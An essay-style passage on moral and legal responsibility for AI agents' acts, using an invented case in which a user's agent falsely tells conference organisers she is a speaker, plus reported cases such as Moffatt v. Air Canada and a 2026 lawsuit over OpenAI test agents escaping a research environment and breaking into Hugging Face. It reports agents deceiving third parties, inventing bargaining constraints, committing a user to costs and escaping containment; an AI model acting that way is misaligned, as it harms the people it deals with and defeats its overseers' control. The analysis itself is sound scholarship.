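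Intent also depends on belief. In an example that Ward and colleagues discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle that way, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, it never occurred to Mara that her instruction might lead anyone to think she was a speaker. By this definition the software intended the deception and she did not, which is the best formal evidence that her intent does not simply pass through the software.

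Another developer's AI agent could have registered her honestly on the same instruction. If its training had penalized false statements by 12 points, lying would have been worth −3 points.

A defender of the tool view can reply that the software's reasons for deceiving the organisers come from Mara's limit. But in Davidson's example, Smith would still have done the shooting even if his only reason to shoot Clifford was that Jones asked him to.

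### Testing for intentions

The numbers in the example are invented, and nobody can directly observe a real system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on behaviour. An observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always follows the best available policy, however its environment changes, and prefers one policy to another only when the first scores strictly higher.

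They apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one AI player on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Its developers wanted it to collect coins, and it had looked as if it was doing so. But when the coin was put in front of it, the player ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. Another player, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

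The test also gave sensible results for GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended the user to get help. In another trial, the model had to get the user to say "banana", which the user would do only after saying "monkey". The model steered the conversation towards monkeys, then moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey".

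A third result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. The refusal could mean that the model had intended to teach him and stopped because he had nothing to learn. Or the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Changing the prompt to vary the outcome may also change the system's beliefs or goals.

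Neither definition requires consciousness or understanding. The behavioural one applies to anything that adapts, so a thermostat that turns off the boiler when sunshine warms the room would count as intending the warmth. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition is broad, and consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational decision-maker. They also set aside intentions for the future, which are the main subject of Bratman's theory. So the formal case shows that an AI agent can have a purpose its user lacks, in a thin sense of "purpose", but not that the software has a mind or could deserve blame.

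### Steady goals and unsteady means

Gabison and Xian, citing work by Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett, describe an "agency gap" between AI agents built on language models and a normal human representative. For instance, irrelevant details in a prompt can change what an AI agent does. An opponent of the separate actor view could object that these agents are too erratic to be actors, but people are actors even though they can be inconsistent too.

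A bigger problem may be identifying the separate actor. The same model can serve many users at once, and the process that wrote to the organisers may have ended before Mara woke up. Anyone who attributes the message to "the AI agent" could mean the model, the product or that run of the software.

In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay report two experiments on how steadily AI agents pursue a goal. In the first, an AI agent had to build a web server with a login system while the researchers' setup caused repeated failures, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In fifty trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up, and it rarely repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when all four types of failure occurred together than when the obstacles were mild, apparently because it could no longer patch its first approach and had to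 start again, sometimes in another programming language.

In the second experiment, pairs of AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and agreed every time. The agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints to improve their bargaining positions, although their instructions mentioned no such tactics. Mara's AI agent did something similar when it claimed that she was a speaker.

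These results would be more convincing if people had done more of the work. Claude Code, an AI coding agent made by Anthropic, designed, ran and provisionally evaluated the experiments with little human steering. The results are compatible with the instability that Gabison and Xian describe, because an AI agent can keep its goal while varying its means. They also partly support both sides. The software came up with the tactics, as the separate actor view would predict, but it kept pursuing the goal the experimenters had set, whatever the obstacle.

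### Calling software's conduct intentional in law

Gervais and Nay argue that courts don't need to decide whether software really has intentions, because legal intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation has no mind. Whether an intention is derived from someone else's therefore matters less in law than it did to Searle.

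Gervais and Nay propose that courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when this serves the purpose of a particular legal rule. Judges would consider how much initiative the system takes, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is and how risky the setting is. Only the first two are much evidence of whether the system has purposes. A system's opacity is a reason not to demand proof of what some human intended, and the presence of children is a reason to be stricter. Calling conduct intentional is thus partly a judgment about who should bear the consequences, and Gervais and Nay accept that the same conduct may be intentional in tort law but not in criminal law.

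They call AI systems agents but don't want the law to treat the systems as persons or hold them liable. In their scheme the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target", and the consequences fall on the people and companies behind it. A court might therefore treat the false claim as deliberate when deciding whether the organisers can recover the discount from Mara, which would make her answerable for the claim without showing that she was its author.

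They are more cautious about criminal law, because punishment makes sense only for something that can be blamed. They suggest asking whether the person who deployed the system consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. This test concerns the decision to deploy, which was that person's own act. As evidence that AI agents bluff accumulates, it becomes harder for people who deploy them in high-risk settings to claim they didn't know about the risk.

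### The argument for a responsibility gap

There may still be cases in which nobody deserves blame. A responsibility gap is a harm for which blame seems called for although no person meets the conditions for it. The argument that autonomous machines create such gaps has four premises:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over some of the harms that autonomous machines cause.
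3. The machines themselves can't be blamed.
4. These harms nevertheless call for someone to blame.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) named the argument and focused on its first two premises. Matthias holds that a person is responsible for an act only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

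Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower but one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable, and its manufacturer could not have predicted this one. Matthias traces the problem to changes in programming. Programmers used to write every line and could look up what a program would do, but they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it.

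A language model usually doesn't keep learning in this way, because its parameters stay fixed while people use it. But it is still opaque, and its behaviour depends on what it reads during a task. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that systems that don't learn can also leave responsibility gaps, especially when many people and organisations each contribute a small part.

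In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. In his example, an aircraft controlled by advanced AI bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. It hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. It has reasons for bombing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but they don't justify the killing.

Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers. They may have warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanding officers are responsible when artillery shells land off target, but a shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer.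 He also thinks nobody can punish the machine, because it can't suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, because in a just war someone must be responsible for the deaths.

### What the user controls

Sparrow relies on the strong principle that if something acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is false of human beings. If I order Brian to kill Scott, Brian's freedom to refuse doesn't excuse me. The principle is more plausible if it covers only harm that nobody ordered or expected, but then the lack of foresight, rather than the machine's autonomy, would explain why nobody is responsible.

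In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. An officer who can't determine which target a weapon selects may still be able to keep it on the ground or send it where there are no civilians. Himmelreich also defends the more general idea that people can be responsible because they are in command. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke likewise answers Sparrow by looking at the whole chain of command instead of a single officer.

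Mara had this kind of control, since she could have withheld her email password or told the software to ask before writing to anyone. So the second premise is usually wrong about control, at least for users who can decide whether to run an AI agent and what it can access. It is more often right about foresight. Mara's power to prevent the lie doesn't make her blameworthy if she had no reason to expect it, but it might if the software had bluffed on earlier trips.

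A commander's responsibility for what his troops do is a form of answerability. We can blame a general for a massacre he should have prevented without saying that he shot anyone. When his troops do what he ordered, we may also credit him with the result, as we credit Caesar with building a bridge, but we don't credit him with what they do unasked.

### An actor used as an instrument

Köhler accepts that AI systems are actors but still thinks people can be responsible for using them as instruments. He calls them *minimal agents*, Himmelreich's term for actors that lack the capacities required for moral responsibility. Animals and young children are the standard examples. When people use animals as instruments, we don't find it mysterious that those people are responsible for the results. Köhler sees no difference in principle between these cases and using AI systems under human supervision.

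On Köhler's reply, something can be both an actor and a tool, so we don't have to choose between the two, as the tool view seemed to require. The user can also still be the author of some of what the agent does. If a woman sets her dog on a burglar, she attacks him, even though the dog does the biting. If the dog then runs off and bites a postman, she may have to answer for letting it loose, but she did not attack the postman. Similarly, Mara can be the author of the booking because she used the software to make it. The reply doesn't make her the author of the false claim unless she was using the software to get a discount by whatever means it found.

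### Working together with the human in charge

Köhler was responding to Sven Nyholm, whose *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) argues that we should first ask what kind of actor a machine is. Nyholm thinks current systems have *supervised agency*, meaning that they pursue goals within certain rules, under someone with the authority to stop them or take over. He regards this as the human and the machine acting together, so he turns to theories of responsibility for joint action, with the human as the partner in charge. Similarly, a father who takes his six-year-old shoplifting is to blame for the theft they commit together, even if she puts most of the things in the bag.

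This reply is the most ambitious, because it would make the user a joint author of what the AI agent does. Köhler objects that something can act under supervision without collaborating with its supervisor. A guard can supervise prisoners digging a ditch without digging it with them. He also expects current AI systems to lack the capacities that collaboration requires, which fits Yao's conclusion that they only imitate shared activity.

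Even if Nyholm is right, joint authorship has limits. If two people rob a bank and one of them, to the other's horror, shoots a cashier, they robbed the bank together but only one of them shot anybody. The law may still punish both for the death. Likewise, if the false claim went beyond what Mara and her AI agent were doing together, it would be the software's act alone. She was also asleep, so her supervision was only the ability to stop something she didn't know about. The only part of Nyholm's proposal that still applies to her is that whoever is in charge should answer for the result.

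### Whether software can be blamed

Few philosophers in this debate reject the third premise. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* defends it by arguing that robots are engineered and so can't have the kind of autonomy that moral responsibility requires. Sparrow's argument about suffering is less persuasive, because we blame the dead for what they did even though we can no longer punish them.

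Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers is more helpful. A child soldier can make decisions that his commander doesn't control, but he doesn't understand the moral significance of killing well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will occupy the same position, with too much autonomy for us to attribute their acts to someone else and too little to be responsible themselves. But the example suggests a reply to him. We blame the adults who send children into battle, and we blame them more because the children aren't responsible. If AI agents are minimal agents in Köhler's sense, we would be justified in taking a similar attitude to people who give them dangerous tasks.

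### Whether anyone has to be blamed

Many harms are nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute radio delay. Nobody is responsible, so society shares the cost. Defenders of the gap have to explain why a harm caused by an AI agent is different. Sparrow argues that we owe it to enemies killed in war that someone be responsible for their deaths. We have no similar obligation to conference organisers who are short of 150 euros.

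Another explanation comes from psychology. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher cites evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want punishment in proportion to the culprit's blame. They will punish people who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves the punisher worse off. As robots take on more tasks, they will cause more harm, but the robots won't deserve punishment. Their makers often won't deserve it either, because they neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the risk. Where a large team built the robot, each member's share of the blame may be very small compared with the damage. Danaher calls the result a *retribution gap*, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment.

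Danaher distinguishes this gap from a gap in compensation, which lawmakers could close with insurance or with rules that make someone pay regardless of fault. Victims who are compensated still have no culprit to blame. After the 2008 financial crisis, people were not satisfied with fines for banks and called for individual bankers to be punished.

Danaher acknowledges the objection that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping the punishment he deserves, and someone who believes in giving people what they deserve has nothing to complain about. He answers that the unsatisfied desire to punish is still dangerous because it can lead people to pick a scapegoat. He was thinking of manufacturers and programmers, but the user of an AI agent is more exposed than either. Mara's name was on the message, and the organisers have probably never heard of the developer.

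Danaher also considers holding senior managers responsible for their companies' robots, as military commanders are for their troops. Blaming managers would be fairer if they knew the rule in advance. But this would be a new rule about who must answer for the machines, and it wouldn't make the machines' acts the managers' acts.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is an abundance of responsibility. On this account, the company that trained the model, the company that built the product and Mara might all be responsible for the false claim, and the difficulty would be dealing with so many responsible parties. Both replies are about answerability, and several people can be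 answerable for a lie even if none of them told it.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate wrongly treats responsibility as one thing. They separate four kinds of gap. The first is the culpability gap that Matthias and Sparrow describe, in which everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The second is a gap in moral accountability, which arises when people can't explain their own conduct to each other. If the organisers ask Mara why she said she was a speaker, she has no answer, even if they aren't angry with her. The third is a gap in public accountability, as when officials rely on a private company's AI system and citizens can't find out why the officials made a decision. The fourth is a gap in active responsibility, which means noticing one's duty to prevent harm and being able and willing to fulfil it. Mara had this problem before she went to bed if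 she never considered that software with access to her email might deceive someone.

A remedy for one of these gaps may not address the others. If the AI agent keeps a log of its steps, Mara can use it to tell the organisers how the message came about, but the log won't make her culpable for the message. If the law makes her repay the discount, that alone doesn't give the organisers an explanation. And even if philosophers showed that there was no culpability gap, users might still fail to think about what their AI agents could do.

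Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore recommend designing for *meaningful human control*, so that a system, including the people and institutions around it, responds to the relevant human reasons and capacities. The other replies concern whom to connect with an act after it has happened, whereas this proposal would change what AI agents do. It could also give users more authorship of their agents' actions, because a step that responds to all of a user's relevant reasons is more plausibly part of carrying out her plan. Mara had a reason to save money and a reason not to lie to people she was about to meet. If her AI agent had responded to both, it might have left her a note that the trip would cost 940 euros and asked whether she still wanted to go.

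## Answering for an AI agent without being the author of its acts

Mara's AI agent left no such note, and the conference organisers are 150 euros short. On the fifth view, they can recover the money without anyone deciding who deceived them. Mara gave software access to her email and left it running overnight. If that was risky, the law can make her answer for the harm that followed, as French law makes parents answer for a window their child breaks.

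The law has two main ways of making Mara pay for harm her AI agent causes without treating its acts as hers. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she was careless, for instance in choosing the software or in giving it so much access. Under strict liability, she pays however careful she was. Neither rule requires that she intended the harm.

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules about speech, copyright and crime depend on what the person who did the harm intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024) worry in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that companies could escape these rules by giving an employee's work to software, which they think has no intentions in the human sense. They want courts to judge AI systems by objective standards, which look at conduct instead of states of mind.

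The law already holds people liable for results they didn't want, and it does so in two ways. Sometimes it ascribes an intention. In tort law, someone who knows that a result is substantially certain to follow from her act counts as intending it, even if she didn't want it. At other times the law compares what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, so a driver who does his best and still drives badly is negligent. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Under their proposal, where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human being, courts would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the system acted reasonably.

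Ayres and Balkin's argument depends on why the law considers states of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state can't convict someone of making threats unless he had some awareness that his words were threatening. Justice Kagan explained that without that requirement, people who are unsure where the legal line is will say less than the law allows. Ayres and Balkin reply that software has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

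But developers and users will pay the damages, not the software, and they can be frightened. A developer that had to pay for every false sentence about a politician might train its model to avoid discussing politicians altogether. Ayres and Balkin consider the people who want to read what AI systems write, and answer that the law doesn't excuse a malicious libel because it has willing readers. Their answer doesn't address the true statements that would disappear along with the false ones. The standard of reasonable care is the better protection, since a developer can meet it and still make some mistakes.

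In Ayres and Balkin's main example, a person asks a language model to list someone's crimes and gets invented ones, with dates. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because it doesn't research anything before answering. The company that trained the model, the one that adapted it and the one that offers it to the public would each owe a duty of care suited to its role. The person who typed the request does have intentions, and ordinary libel law applies to her if she publishes the list. She should have checked it first, because models are known to invent things. Ayres and Balkin allow that better models may one day make it reasonable to skip the check.

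Mara had no chance to check the message, because the AI agent sent it while she slept. Ayres and Balkin offer two routes to making her liable. Under the first, the software acts on her behalf and must meet the standard of a reasonable human assistant. No reasonable assistant would have passed her off as a speaker, so she would have to pay even if she had been careful. Under the second, her liability depends on how carefully she chose and supervised the software, so she might owe nothing if she picked a reputable product and set sensible limits. Ayres and Balkin accept both routes, but they also hold that people shouldn't get a lower duty of care by using software instead of a person, which favours the first. Whether that stricter route is fair to someone booking a holiday depends on how closely she resembles an employer.

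### Employers, contractors and frolics

If a delivery driver on his round carelessly hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue both the driver and his employer, even if the company hired him carefully, trained him well and maintained the van. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the superior answer". It applies only if the employee committed a legal wrong and did so within the scope of his job. The usual justifications are that the employer profits from the work, can prevent accidents and can spread their cost through prices and insurance, none of which implies that the employer committed the wrong itself.

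These justifications apply to Mara only in part. She benefits from the software, but she has no customers to share the cost with, and she knows much less than the developer about how to make it honest. They apply much better to a travel agency that runs thousands of AI agents.

The rule generally doesn't cover independent contractors. Courts traditionally distinguish them from employees by whether the person who hired the worker had the right to control how he did the work (the control test). A family can tell a plumber to fix a leak but not how to solder the joint. If he floods the flat below, the neighbours must usually sue him rather than the family. Courts also consider who supplies the tools, whether the worker has a trade of his own and whether he is paid by the hour or by the job. The family could still be liable for hiring someone obviously incompetent, and people who commission inherently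 dangerous work, such as blasting, can be liable for what their contractors do.

Mara's AI agent looks rather like the plumber, since she specified the result and left the method to it. But treating it as a contractor would give users a better case for not paying the less they supervised their AI agents. One answer is that the test is about the right to control the work, whether or not anyone uses it, and Mara could have given the software more detailed instructions at any time. Another is that the contractor rule is tolerable only because the neighbours can sue the plumber, who probably has insurance. If the software is in the plumber's position, someone else has to pay in its place, most obviously the developer.

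Employers are also not liable for everything their employees do. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian in a London street where the master said the cart should not have been. Baron Parke told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded the pedestrian £30. Yao uses both this distinction and the control test to allocate liability for AI agents.

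The modern American version of the rule depends on the employee's purpose. An act is outside the scope of his job if it belongs to a separate course of conduct that he doesn't intend to serve his employer at all. Mara's software wasn't on a separate course of this kind, because it lied to save her money. But the test is hard to apply if, as Ayres and Balkin think, software has no intentions.

*Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) suggests a way around the problem. A drunk Coast Guard sailor, returning at night to his ship in a Brooklyn dry dock, turned wheels on the dock wall that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks and damaged the dock. Although the sailor was serving no government purpose, the appeals court held the government liable because damage by sailors going to and from a ship is a characteristic risk of keeping the ship in the dock. A court could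 likewise ask whether bluffing is a characteristic risk of letting AI agents look for discounts. The invented budget ceilings in Gervais and Nay's negotiation experiment suggest that it is.

### Tigers, horses and power tools

The law of animals is an older model of liability for something that moves by itself. At common law, the keeper of a tiger has to pay for harm caused by its wild nature, even if he took every precaution. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if the harm came from a dangerous tendency that is unusual in dogs and that he knew this dog had. Many American states have replaced this rule with statutes that make owners liable even for a dog's first bite.

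English law has its own statute on liability for animals, which the House of Lords applied in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Some horses, frightened by something unknown, broke out of their field, ran onto a main road and collided with a car. The keepers had to compensate the driver even though they had fenced the field properly.

If the common law treated AI agents like dogs, Mara would be strictly liable only if she had noticed her software bluffing on an earlier trip, whereas if it treated them like tigers, she would be strictly liable from the first night. The rule for tigers is stricter because keeping one remains dangerous even with all reasonable care. That is hard to say of software that books flights, but much easier to say of software that can break into computer networks.

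Product liability puts the cost on the developer. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a home power tool and hit its user on the head, California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product without proof of negligence. Ayres and Balkin consider design defects the best analogy for a badly trained AI system. In design cases, American courts commonly weigh the product's risks against its usefulness and ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have made it safer at an acceptable cost. Training that penalized false statements more heavily might be such an alternative. But product liability mostly covers injuries and damaged property, so it wouldn't help organisers who had lost only money. The European Union's new rules, for products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly count software as a product but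 have a similar limit.

### The excuse that the AI did it

A defendant may object to any of these models by arguing that the software acted by itself. California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, limits this defence. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central provision, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The provision therefore covers users as well as developers.

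AB 316 does not make anyone liable. A plaintiff who alleges negligence still has to prove that the defendant was careless. The defendant may still raise other defences, offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. In a Californian court, Mara could say that nobody in her position would have expected the lie, or that the developer should pay. She couldn't defend herself by saying that the software did it by itself. On the separate actor view, that might well be true, but the statute makes it irrelevant to her liability.

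Because AB 316 leaves foreseeability open, defendants are likely to argue about it instead. A developer might say that nobody could have predicted the exact steps that led to the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that negligence law shouldn't excuse developers for this reason. An older case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), supports that position. Workmen had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and a freak explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords held that it was enough that burns were foreseeable, even though an explosion was not. As with intention, the result depends on how the act is described. If software poses as a speaker at a conference in Lisbon to get a lower price, that particular lie is hard to foresee, but it isn't hard to foresee that the software would say something false to get the discount.

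In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt brought a claim against the airline over wrong information from the chatbot on its website. Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. It linked to a page where the airline stated the opposite. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

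Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that it wasn't liable for what its representatives, including a chatbot, said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

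The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it fits the fifth view only in part, because the tribunal attributed the chatbot's words to Air Canada before finding the airline careless. That attribution was easy because the chatbot was on the airline's own website, whereas Mara's AI agent wrote to strangers on her behalf.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The largest test so far concerns AI agents that a developer was running itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed research environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, OpenAI said the agents were trying to pass a test and reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers. If that is right, they were still working on the task they had been given, so they were not on a frolic.

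California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) puts the alleged totals at 700 agents and 17,600 actions. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the agents' escape in the preceding weeks, and that the company has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

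The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to take proper care and deceived the public about that failure, although at one point it calls the episode "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company had done the hacking. It rejects talk of "rogue" AI and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards during testing while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. These are all things people at the company allegedly did or failed to do, so the case could succeed even if the break-in itself was nobody's act.

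The legal claims match this account. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, penalties of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of profits. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the response OpenAI's spokesperson gave the Associated Press. He said that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

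A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI in September on a different theory. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's claim that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". That claim alone would make OpenAI answerable for the break-in, but would not make the break-in OpenAI's own act. However, Bot Mutiny reports that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something to access it. LASST therefore pleads the break-in as OpenAI's own offence, and cites AB 316 to stop the company from blaming its software. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

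Even under AB 316, LASST still has to show that OpenAI *knowingly* accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. It alleges that the AI agents had reached the internet by 26 May through a tool called Artifactory and took control of the tool a month later. OpenAI allegedly took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, three days before the agents turned to Hugging Face. If true, this is strong evidence that OpenAI was careless, but weaker evidence that anyone there knew about the break-in, which the company says it learned of from Hugging Face.

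LASST also alleges that some of the AI agents recognised in their reasoning that what they were doing was "out of scope and unethical". The law often treats an employer as knowing what its employees know. If courts did the same with software, OpenAI might count as having known about the break-in while it was happening. But if the software is only an instrument, it has no knowledge to attribute to the company. So a claim that depends on knowledge revives the dispute between the tool view and the separate actor view, which California's case mostly avoids.

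### What liability leaves undecided

The fifth view's main attraction is that victims can get compensation even if there is a responsibility gap and nobody deserves blame, though they still have to seek it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. California's penalties would go to the state, and LASST isn't seeking damages, so neither case would pay for the repairs.

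Liability also requires someone to sue. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability doesn't cover AI agents that have no owner. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that compares AI agents with corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All three have had legal personality, but each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person in that position. This is a serious gap in the fifth view, though it doesn't affect Mara, whose name and payment card are on everything.

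Suppose she repays the 150 euros, and a year later she has to state on a visa form whether she has ever made a false statement to obtain money. She can't get the answer from the judgment against her. If it rested on strict liability, the court never considered whether she made a statement at all.

Promises have the same problem. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless. If the airline had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had still given the wrong answer, a negligence claim would have failed. But if the answer had been a binding promise by Air Canada, the airline would have owed the reduction however careful it had been. Compensation also can't replace consent, since a surgeon who operates on the wrong patient and pays her damages has still operated without her consent.

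Criminal law is an even harder case for the view because many crimes require intent. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to act. Johnson (2026) finds in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may give no clear answer. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI's rival Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

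If courts applied Ayres and Balkin's objective standard here, they could convict a person of hacking because she had been careless with software. Ayres and Balkin explain that the law looks at states of mind to protect human liberty. That reason counts against an objective standard here, because the person who would go to prison is human.

Defenders of the view can reply that it was never meant to determine who lied or who broke in. Ayres and Balkin describe technology as a relationship between groups of people, and hold that people are always "the real parties in interest". They care about who has to reduce the risks of AI systems and who pays when harm occurs. They mention a 2023 bill that would have made people liable, without proof of intent, for some violations of securities law by AI systems, unless those people had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violations. On this approach,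 courts can keep words like "fraud" for people who meant to deceive, and regulate everyone else through duties of care.

This is a good reply if the aim is to protect the organisers or Hugging Face. Legislators could also extend it to criminal law without anyone being convicted of something they didn't intend. They could make it a crime to test hacking-capable AI agents in an environment the tester knows is insecure. A company would then be convicted for running the test, and the jury wouldn't have to decide who had broken into anything.

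## Whether steps the AI agent chose fall within the user's intent

A real case resembles Mara's invented trip. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. In Yao's retelling, while Heyneman slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and accepted a corporate sponsorship deal that would cost Heyneman 24,000 Swiss francs, or about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

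Heyneman had not asked for a sponsorship or for a message to a Swiss businessman, but it would be odd for him to disown the message. People use AI agents to leave the steps to them, so if users could disown every step they hadn't requested, they could disown nearly everything. We therefore need a way to tell which unrequested steps fall within the user's intent.

### Four tests for a step nobody requested

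The *means-end test* is whether the step helps reach the user's goal. For example, writing to a businessman with contacts in Davos may help get a meeting there.

The *fit test* applies Bratman's filter of admissibility to steps an AI agent chooses for the user. A step passes if the user could add it to her plans without giving up anything she already intends or breaking a limit she has set. Her plans count even if she never mentioned them.

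Under the *authority test*, which comes from American agency law, a step falls within the user's intent if a reasonable representative with the same instructions and information as the AI agent would have thought it necessary or incidental to the user's objective. A plan the user kept to herself does not affect the result.

The *foresight test* asks whether she expected the step or should have expected it.

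The executor view uses the means-end and fit tests, and also requires the user's continuing intention to guide the step. The representative view uses the authority test. On the tool view, we can conclude that Mara did something without using any of these tests, but we need a test of this kind to decide which of the software's steps she did intentionally. The table applies all four tests to the Lisbon trip and to Davos.

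| Step | Means-end | Fit | Authority | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking the flight for 640 euros | Yes | Yes, apart from the dinner | Yes | Yes |
| Accepting the airline's terms | Yes | Yes, unless a term conflicts with her plans | Yes, if the ticket requires them | Yes, in outline |
| Cancelling the dinner | No | Unsettled | Depends on past practice | Missing the dinner, yes; the message, perhaps |
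| Claiming that Mara is a speaker | Yes | Probably not | No | Depends on the description and on earlier trips |
| Agreeing to the Davos sponsorship | Yes | No | No | Some expense, but hardly this one |

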